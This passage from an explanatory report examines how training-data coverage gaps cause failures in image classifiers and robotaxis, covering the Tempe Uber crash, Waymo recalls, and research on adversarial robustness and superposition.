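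Poor photographs could produce a similar pattern, since default camera settings often suit lighter skin better. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which had the most consistent pose and lighting. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in those portraits and made no mistakes on anyone else.

None of the companies disclosed its training data, so a coverage gap can only be inferred from the error rates. Skin colour may not be the direct cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may be correlated with face shapes or gender presentation that were rare in the training data. By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Most of the mistakes were therefore avoidable, as the definition of insufficient training requires,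 although the companies may have changed more than their data.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar positions

A dataset can contain many chairs and still have a gap if nearly all of them stand upright in typical rooms. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that large image collections consist mainly of photographs people wanted to share online, which favours certain backgrounds and angles. They paid nearly 6,000 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Instructions on the worker's phone specified, at random, one of four kinds of room, one of 50 ways to turn the object and one of three camera angles. After discarding about half the pictures, the team had 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

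On the 113 kinds of object that the test set shares with ImageNet, the accuracy of six leading ImageNet-trained networks from 2012 to 2018 dropped by 40–45% compared with ImageNet pictures of the same kinds. In a preliminary test, people got about 95% right.

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to changes in room, rotation and camera angle. For one network, accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. These figures probably overstate the effects, because the team ranked the conditions from best to worst separately for each kind of object and then averaged, which includes chance differences. With about 40 photographs of each object per room, chance alone could produce a spread of more than 10 points. The ranking doesn't affect the overall drop.

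Extra examples helped only partly. Retraining one network's last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures of each shared kind of object raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and using 64 pictures of each raised it to 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points. But the experiment probably understates what new data could do, because it left the earlier layers unchanged. If those layers never learned to represent an upside-down chair, retraining the last layer does little to help the network recognize one.

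### How accuracy depends on the number of examples

CLIP models train on pictures from the web and their captions. They can then classify a picture by finding which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a goldfish", fits it best. Developers call this "zero-shot" classification because the model is not trained on labelled examples of the classes it chooses between. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined how often those classes appeared in the training data.

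The researchers searched five training datasets for 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of object, taken from 27 test datasets. They counted a picture only if its caption contained the concept and a separate image-tagging model also found it in the picture. The table gives the average accuracy of two of their models for concepts with different numbers of matching pictures.

| Training data | None found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
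|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, about 3 million pairs | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| LAION-400M, about 400 million pairs (largest model) | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

Accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

In the table, b is about 10 points for the small dataset and 6 for the large one. Each further gain of that size requires ten times as many examples.

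The same pattern appeared in image generators and in a model trained on purely synthetic pictures. It remained after the team removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures. However, the study mostly compares different concepts and does not test the effect of adding pictures of a single concept. Rare concepts may also be harder, since many of them are particular bird species or aircraft models. The large model scored 60.4% on concepts with no matching pictures, so a count of zero doesn't mean a model will fail on a concept. The search may have missed some pictures, and the model may have learned from related concepts.

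Udandarao and colleagues also built a test, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They say models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet, but their full results for 40 models include a difference of about 37 points. The best model scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on "Let It Wag!", a difference of 11.5 points.

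### What has changed in current models

Strong image models no longer show the large drop in accuracy on ObjectNet. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures, roughly 4,000 times as many as in ImageNet's training set. It scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 88.2% on the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The two tests have different numbers of classes, so these scores don't prove that odd angles have become easy. On all 313 kinds of object in ObjectNet, the model scored 79.0%.

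The same model did much worse on objects and people that are rarer in training data. It identified 41.1% of pictures in a test with 2,101 finely divided classes of plants and animals, many of them rare, though some of the errors must come from the difficulty of telling so many species apart. It identified 62.3% in Dollar Street, a set of photographs from under-represented populations. The nearest competitor scored 31.5% on the plant and animal test but nearly matched the model on the 113 ObjectNet classes (88.0%), so a good score on common objects is a poor guide to performance on rare ones.

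Models also still perform unequally across groups of people. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested models for eight tasks, such as finding faces and estimating body poses, on 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. They confirmed several known biases and found a previously undocumented one, lower performance on older people. An accompanying article on the dataset, *FHIBE*, reports that models tended to do better on younger people and lighter skin, though this varied by model and task.

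The evidence is less direct for the newest general-purpose models. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, each with an ordinary version and an "out-of-distribution" version meant to differ from it. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the ordinary versions and 80.6% on the others, Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. None of these models had been trained on the puzzles for the test, so they may have scored lower on the second set because it was harder, not because it was less familiar.

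### Measuring coverage

Developers can look for gaps in the data by counting the examples in each subgroup, but the counts shrink quickly as they combine traits. The dataset of Xiang and colleagues has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. If a model gets all nine right, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 28%, at the 95% confidence level. Counting also works only for subgroups that someone has thought of and labelled.

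Combinatorial coverage asks for less. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed it for ordinary software, in which most failures depend on only a few conditions at once. The developer lists attributes of the input with their possible values, and then computes

t-way coverage = (combinations of t values found in the data) / (combinations of t values that are possible)

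Suppose a road scene can have one of four kinds of weather, three of lighting, three of road and four of road user. There are 144 full combinations but only 73 pairs of values, such as "fog and cyclist". Each picture contains six pairs, and 16 well-chosen pictures can contain all 73. For a trained network, a more useful figure is the share of pairs found in use that are missing from the training data.

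Under this measure, a pair counts as covered after a single picture, but Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising after thousands. The result also depends on which attributes are listed. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every property of the world that matters to a driving system, so a dataset can reach 100% coverage of the list and still lack something important.

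A measure of distance needs no list. The developer passes each picture through the network, records its activations φ in a late layer, and finds the nearest training example:

d(x) = the smallest ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖ over all training examples xᵢ

Activations work better than raw pixels for measuring an input's distance from the training data, because moving an object slightly changes many pixels without changing what the object is. A large distance suggests that the input is unfamiliar, and a later section discusses its use as an alarm. A small distance is weaker evidence that the input is familiar, because a network that has never learned to tell scooter riders from pedestrians may give both nearly the same activations.

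Similarity to the training pictures and the frequency of a concept in them also seem to affect accuracy separately. When Udandarao and colleagues removed the training pictures closest to the test pictures, accuracy fell substantially, so similar examples help. But among the concepts that remained, accuracy was still higher for the more frequent ones.

### Why neuron coverage measures something else

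Neuron coverage sounds like a measure of the same thing. It borrows an idea from software testing, where engineers check that their tests execute every line of a program:

neuron coverage = (units that at least one test input activates above a threshold) / (all units)

Neuron coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network, not whether the training data matched the world. A network trained on data without scooters may have no unit that responds to them. Tests that also lack scooters can then reach 100% neuron coverage without revealing the gap.

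Neuron coverage is also a doubtful measure of test quality. If each unit responds to 5% of pictures, independently of the others, 100 random pictures will activate about 99.4% of the units, so good and poor test sets soon get nearly the same score. Strange or noisy pictures can raise the score without resembling anything the network will process in use. The comparison with lines of code is weak because a faulty line does no harm until the program runs it, while a network's mistakes usually come from many units together, each of which may have been active in earlier tests. The score also depends on the activation threshold, which the tester chooses.

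Activations can still reveal confusions between classes. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, recorded how often each unit was active for each class and compared the resulting patterns. The network may mix up two classes whose patterns are very similar. On average, 72.6% of the confusions their tool reported were genuine. But the tool compares only classes the network already has, so it cannot detect a kind of object the developers left out.

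### Underfitting and misleading cues

A network may also make mistakes because it underfits, meaning it has not learned even its training examples well, or because it relies on a misleading cue, such as the background. Error rates on three sets of images help distinguish these problems from a coverage gap.

| Problem | Training examples | New examples from the same source | Examples from use |
|---|---|---|---|
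| Underfitting | Many mistakes | Many mistakes | Many mistakes |
| Coverage gap | Few | Few | Many, on the rare kinds of input |
| Misleading cue | Few | Few | Many, wherever the cue is absent or points to the wrong answer |

Longer training or a larger network can cure underfitting without new data, and a larger network can also help with rare concepts. Among the models Udandarao and colleagues tested on LAION-400M, a small one got 46.4% right for concepts with one to ten matching pictures, and the largest got 58.9%. Both saw the same data, so some of the small model's errors on rare concepts came from the limits of the network.

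A tester can detect a misleading cue by changing the cue and leaving the object alone, for example by putting the same chair in a bathroom. Tian and colleagues report that one network often labelled a man with a baby as a woman. Men and babies may each be common in the training data, so counting them separately would show no problem. But if pictures of men with babies are rare, a rule that treats a baby as a sign of a woman causes few errors in training. The shortage of such pictures is also a coverage gap, which two-way combinatorial coverage could find if the combination were absent altogether. Failures on ObjectNet could likewise come from a coverage gap or a misleading cue, since its pictures are unusual and also remove cues that earlier networks could exploit.

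### Repairing a gap with data

The most direct repair is to collect the missing examples. In the road-scene example, raising the number from 10 to 1,000 would match the scene's share in use. If accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points per tenfold increase, as for the two CLIP models above, the error rate on these scenes would fall from 40% to between 20% and 28%. Finding the extra pictures would require searching about a million images from use. The pictures could also be staged. Barbu and colleagues estimate that each photograph took about a minute and a half, which cost 25 cents at 10 dollars an hour, before they discarded half the results.

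Downloading more pictures from the web is cheaper but may leave the same gaps. Udandarao and colleagues compared four web datasets of very different sizes and found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between their concept frequencies, so a concept that is rare in one tends to be rare in the others. Datasets made to expose gaps often cannot be used for training. The terms of ObjectNet and of the dataset by Xiang and colleagues forbid it, and a test loses much of its value once models have trained on it.

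Synthetic pictures can supply scenes that are rare or dangerous to stage, but image generators have coverage gaps too. Udandarao and colleagues found that three of them often drew rare concepts wrongly, including the ocarina, a small wind instrument. A CLIP model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs scored 9.2% on their rare-concept test, compared with 11.5% for the same design trained on 12 million real pairs. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different concepts. Abrecht and colleagues suggest recording in varied real conditions because such recordings also capture details that nobody thought to specify. Combining real and synthetic data can help. *Perception Encoder* reports that further training on 22 million real videos with machine-written captions raised the ObjectNet score from 87.1% to 88.2%.

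Reweighting uses the examples that developers already have. It multiplies each example's loss by a chosen weight vᵢ:

minimise Σ vᵢℓᵢ(w) / Σ vᵢ

A weight of 100 makes the ten rare scenes count like 1,000, and showing them to the network 100 times as often has much the same effect, but neither adds any new pictures. If a large network has already memorised the ten, their loss is close to zero and remains very small when multiplied by 100. The weight also multiplies the effect of label errors by 100. In the web datasets that Udandarao and colleagues examined, between 5% and 36% of pictures had no concept in common with their captions, so a group of ten could easily include a mismatched one. If the network is too small to fit all the data, improving results on rare scenes may worsen them on common ones.

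Giving some training examples more weight does not help with a kind of input that has no examples, and nobody can collect or synthesise examples of something they have not thought of. For this reason ISO 21448, the car safety standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires manufacturers to keep monitoring for new risks once a system is on the road.

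## Robotaxis in situations they were not prepared for

Some failures of driverless cars in real traffic are publicly documented in detail, because in the United States manufacturers must report safety defects to the government and federal investigators examine some crashes. It is still hard to show that insufficient training caused a given failure. A driverless car combines neural networks with sensors, maps and rules written by engineers, and any of these can be at fault even if the training data were adequate.

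### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's records. The table summarizes the timeline in the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

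| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
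| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

To predict an object's path, the software combined its earlier positions with a typical goal for objects of that kind. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. As a result, it kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

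Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if the label stayed the same for long enough.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do for fear that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. In such cases, Uber had designed the car to sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

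A correct prediction would have helped only if it had come early enough. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by at most 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. From 44.6 mph, the stopping distance was therefore about

25.6 m (while braking builds up) + 16.2 m (at full braking) ≈ 42 m

The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle. If the software had predicted her path correctly then, the car could have stopped in time even within Uber's limits, but a third of a second later it would have been too late.

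### Which part of the Uber car failed

NTSB documented several faults besides the unstable label, including the discarded positions, the missing goal and the delay in braking. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency brake whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

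Of these faults, only the unstable label is a likely result of insufficient training. People pushing bicycles across a road at night may have been rare in Uber's training data, but the NTSB gives no count of such examples. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber therefore probably had recordings of similar scenes, although it may not have labelled them or used them in training.

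The cause of the missing goal is easier to identify. Uber knew that people might cross away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators to watch for them, but its engineers did not account for this when they designed the path prediction. More pictures of pedestrians would not have changed that design. Consistently labeling her as a pedestrian might have prevented the crash, but so might keeping her earlier positions when the label changed, since they would have shown her moving sideways under any label.

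A soft error is an unlikely explanation. The software mislabelled the woman in several ways over more than four seconds, which a brief corruption of one value would not normally cause. The car also reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, although this does not rule out silent data corruption.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018. By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, permitted hard braking to soften a collision and left Volvo's emergency brake on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The correct label suggests that the software had also become better at recognizing objects, whether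 through training or a new way of combining sensor data. Road conditions were much easier than those in the simulation. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, Uber was driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

### School buses and floods

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars. When it recalls them, it usually updates their software or restricts where they drive. It also files a report giving its own account of the recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

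In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, as the law requires, but drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car was in the bus's way and moved it on.

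Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. Good Morning America reported that schools in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses since August. The faulty release may not explain all of them, because Waymo discovered the problem while investigating "increased rates" of such events, which implies that its cars had sometimes passed stopped buses before the release.

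The cars had evidently recognised the buses, since they stopped or slowed for them. The remedy gave staying put for a school bus priority over getting out of the way, which suggests that the software had ranked these two aims badly, more than that it had lacked training data. Waymo may have trained a new prediction network on too few school-bus stops, but the filing does not mention training.

All the affected cars received the update between 5 and 17 November 2025. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, when some cars may still have been running the old software, so the filing does not show whether the update worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in early December the Austin schools still wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law.

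In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. It may have misjudged the depth because its training included few deep floods. But Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping "on higher speed roadways", so the cause may instead have been a rule that depended on the type of road.

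Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of such floods. This can prevent accidents but does not make the software better at handling water. On 11 May NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's cars also drove into closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

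Waymo attributes the defect to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A failure to recognise the zone could come from a gap in the training data, but if the software recognised the zone and gave more weight to another hazard, training it on more pictures of cones might not help.

The filing is more definite about the Phoenix events, stating that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. This is the strongest evidence of a coverage gap in any of the Waymo filings described here. But the closures were planned, so up-to-date maps could have kept the cars away even if they could not recognise the signs. Waymo's remedy included better identification of planned construction zones and better recognition on the road.

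Soft errors and adversarial examples are much less likely causes. Random soft errors are very unlikely to make seven cars make the same mistake on one day. The filing also doesn't mention anyone tampering with the cones or signs, for example with misleading stickers like those researchers have put on traffic signs.

The remedy also gave construction zones more priority over other hazards, slowed cars that might be in one, and let remote staff help more. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. The problem later returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

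The June update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo's filing lists 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and there were 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts can't be converted to rates without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period. The spring list is also incomplete, since Waymo refers to "other events" that it does not describe.

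Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, in the incident that led directly to regulatory action. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide.

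Waymo issued two more recalls that month, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and as of 30 November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had updated the software before it filed the recall, but too recently to judge whether the update worked.

### Why the filings rarely identify a cause

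Waymo left the cause description field of NHTSA's recall form blank in its school-bus, flood and construction-zone filings, although it explained parts of the cause elsewhere on the form. Its explanations mostly describe what the car did, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether a network's output was wrong or another part of the software handled a correct output wrongly. NTSB could learn more about the cause in the Tempe case because Uber gave it the software's moment-by-moment labels and predictions.

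Even those records do not prove that insufficient training caused the failure, because they do not show whether better training would have prevented it. Waymo could test this for the construction zones by retraining the recognition network on more examples, leaving the rules and maps unchanged, and replaying the recorded approach to the cones. The actual remedies changed several things at once, so if the incidents had stopped after June, nobody outside the company would have known whether new training data, a new order of priorities or better warning of planned closures had stopped them.

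It is therefore safer to say that the cars were unprepared for these situations than that their networks were insufficiently trained. The car safety standard ISO 21448 covers both possibilities, so a manufacturer can comply with it without determining whether insufficient training was the cause.

### What Waymo's average can and cannot show

Despite these incidents, Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's estimate of 841 fewer crashes. The two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

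This is the company's own analysis, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes the study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's, because the analyses cover different distances and may count different kinds of crash.

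An average over all miles does answer the question of whether the cars caused fewer injuries overall in the places and conditions where they drove. Like an overall error rate, though, it can hide very poor performance in rare situations. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 ran through closed construction lanes, or about 2,700 miles in total. If the injury-crash rate there were 100 times the human average for all roads, the expected number of injury crashes in those lanes would be

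2,700 miles × 100 × (1,026 / 271 million miles) ≈ 1

One additional crash would lower the overall reduction from 82.0% to 81.9%.

The school-bus incidents and the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes had no effect on the count of injury crashes, because none led to a collision. This is only limited evidence that such incidents are safe. Even if the 11 incidents were independent, the true chance of a collision per incident could be as high as 24%, at the 95% confidence level. The evidence is weaker than that because they were probably not independent, since several cars with similar software seem to have entered the same closure.

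The average also combines many software versions. The school-bus fault affected most of the fleet for about two months, too short to have much effect on a total built up over years. A record from mostly familiar roads also does not guarantee the same performance somewhere new. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas.

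To judge the danger to construction workers, California's regulators would need to know how often the cars enter a closed lane when they encounter one. The recall filings give the number of closures the cars entered but not the number they avoided, so regulators cannot calculate that rate from them.

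## Whether more training data removes adversarial examples

Whether more training pictures make a network resistant to attack seems to depend on the kind of picture. Pictures that an attack has already altered help considerably, up to a limit. Ordinary pictures seem to help much less. In one experiment, a network trained on 66 million ordinary pictures still failed on most pictures after a barely visible change. More pictures of a rare object usually help a network recognise it. If more pictures also made networks resistant to attack, adversarial vulnerability would be another form of insufficient training, and developers could fix both problems by collecting data.

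### When resisting attacks takes more examples

The best theoretical case for blaming a shortage of data comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They study an artificial problem in which every example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, y = 1 or y = −1, with equal probability. The list is

x = yθ + σz

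where θ is a fixed list that the classifier has to learn, with entries of about 1 in size, z is random noise drawn from a bell curve separately for each number, and σ is the strength of the noise. A simple classifier multiplies each training example by its label y and averages the results to estimate θ. It then uses the estimate as the weights of a linear classifier, and a positive total means class 1.

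Schmidt and colleagues prove that if σ is at most a small constant times the fourth root of d, a single training example is enough for an error rate of 1% or less. An attacker who can change each number by ε makes the problem harder. Apart from very small values of ε, the simple classifier then needs a number of examples proportional to

ε²√d

When the noise is as strong as the theorem allows, no other method can do much better, because any classifier trained on fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d examples gets about half its answers wrong under attack.

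Suppose, for example, that d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. A classifier built from one example misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 new examples. For a new example of class 1, the total averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,550. An attacker who can change each number by 0.25, a twentieth of σ, can lower the total by about 10,170, which makes roughly half the answers wrong. The estimate of θ consists mostly of the noise in the one training example. An attacker can choose the sign of every change to match the estimate, so that each change lowers the total, whereas the noise in a new example has random signs and its effects mostly cancel.

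Averaging four training examples cuts the attacker's success rate to less than one in 1,000. But the theorem allows σ to rise to about 16 when each example contains a million numbers. An average of ten examples is then as easy to attack as one was before, though one is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that the noise is independent and equally large in every number, and that the classifier starts with no information about θ. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may contain less noise, and that a network's design can build in useful information about images. They also describe a case where robustness requires no extra training data. If every number in an example is either 1 or −1, the classifier can round each number it receives to the nearer of the two, which cancels any change smaller than 1. Rounding helped on MNIST, a collection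 of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment is more direct evidence of a data shortage. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on almost all its training pictures but on only 47% of test pictures. The network was therefore large enough to resist attacks on pictures it had seen.

### How far extra pictures have helped

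CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers now use image generators to make more. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network on 500 million samples, with seven synthetic pictures for every real one. Its robust accuracy was 73.71%, compared with the previous record of 71.07%. Another of their networks reached 71.7% on synthetic pictures alone. Data doesn't explain all the progress since 2018, because networks also became larger and training methods improved. All these gains also relied on adversarial training, including on the synthetic pictures.

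To find out how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality. They fitted the results with the formula

loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. A larger network reduces the term with N and more pictures reduce the term with D, but E remains however large both become. Even with perfectly realistic synthetic pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This is a bold extrapolation, to roughly a billion times the computation their best network used.

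The limit may come partly from the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. Assuming people would have recognised all the other attacked pictures, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The team used the three people's answers and GPT-4's to judge that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the object on the label. Some had been changed into convincing pictures of something else. These are not adversarial examples, because the right answer must stay the same after the attack.

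Without the 727 pictures, the network scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%. The match between the human score and the predicted limit could be partly luck, since only three people took part and the attack targeted the network, not them. The 17-point gap on valid pictures is still large, and by this formula more data and computation would close it very slowly.

Less evidence exists on the effect of adding ordinary pictures without attacking them during training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. But the attacks were random changes, masks, altered objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. These test how a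 model copes with unfamiliar pictures, which is closer to testing for gaps in its training data than to searching for the worst possible change.

### Patterns that predict well but break easily

A different explanation implies that ordinary data could never be enough. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that images contain patterns that predict the right answer but that a small change can reverse. Let f(x) be the strength of some pattern in picture x, and let y be 1 or −1 for two classes. The pattern is useful but fragile if

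average of y·f(x) > 0, but average of [min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ)] ≤ 0

Suppose that a faint texture raises certain pixel values by 2/255 in pictures of cats and lowers them by 2/255 in pictures of aeroplanes. A network could classify the pictures almost perfectly by adding up thousands of these values. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 could replace the texture with its opposite. More photographs would contain the same pattern, so a network trained in the ordinary way would still rely on it.

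Ilyas and colleagues supported this view with an experiment. They randomly assigned each training picture a new class, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary trained network gave that class as its answer, and relabelled the picture with that class. Most of the resulting pictures look mislabelled to a person, such as a dog labelled "ship". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it did far better than chance on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. Only the faint changes connected the training pictures with their new labels, so those changes must have contained real information about the classes.

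This is good evidence that attacks exploit more than the quirks of one network. It does not prove that more data would fail to help, because the experiment would also work in the artificial problem of Schmidt and colleagues, where more examples do remove the vulnerability. In the example with 10,000 numbers, the attacker adds or subtracts 0.25 depending on the sign of each entry in the classifier's estimate. About 58% of those signs match θ. A new classifier trained on many such examples with random labels would learn the estimate's signs, and enough of them match θ that it would get only about 0.1% of unaltered examples wrong.

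### Many features in few dimensions

Superposition is a proposed explanation based on how a network stores information. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature it recognises, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, so if it stores 100 features, their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs because only a few features are present at once.

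If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, then a later layer that looks for feature j receives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other features. The sum is called interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit it by changing many features slightly. Suppose that each of the 99 other features overlaps feature j by 0.2, a realistic figure for 100 features in 20 dimensions. If an attacker changes each by 0.05 in the most damaging direction, the interference is 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 1, as much as if feature j were fully present. Random changes of the same size would typically produce only about 0.1.

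Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks trained to compress a list of 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct it. They trained 30 of these networks and varied how often each feature was present, because networks use more superposition when features are rare. They then attacked each network by altering its inputs, with changes 10% as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and interference was about twice as strong in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

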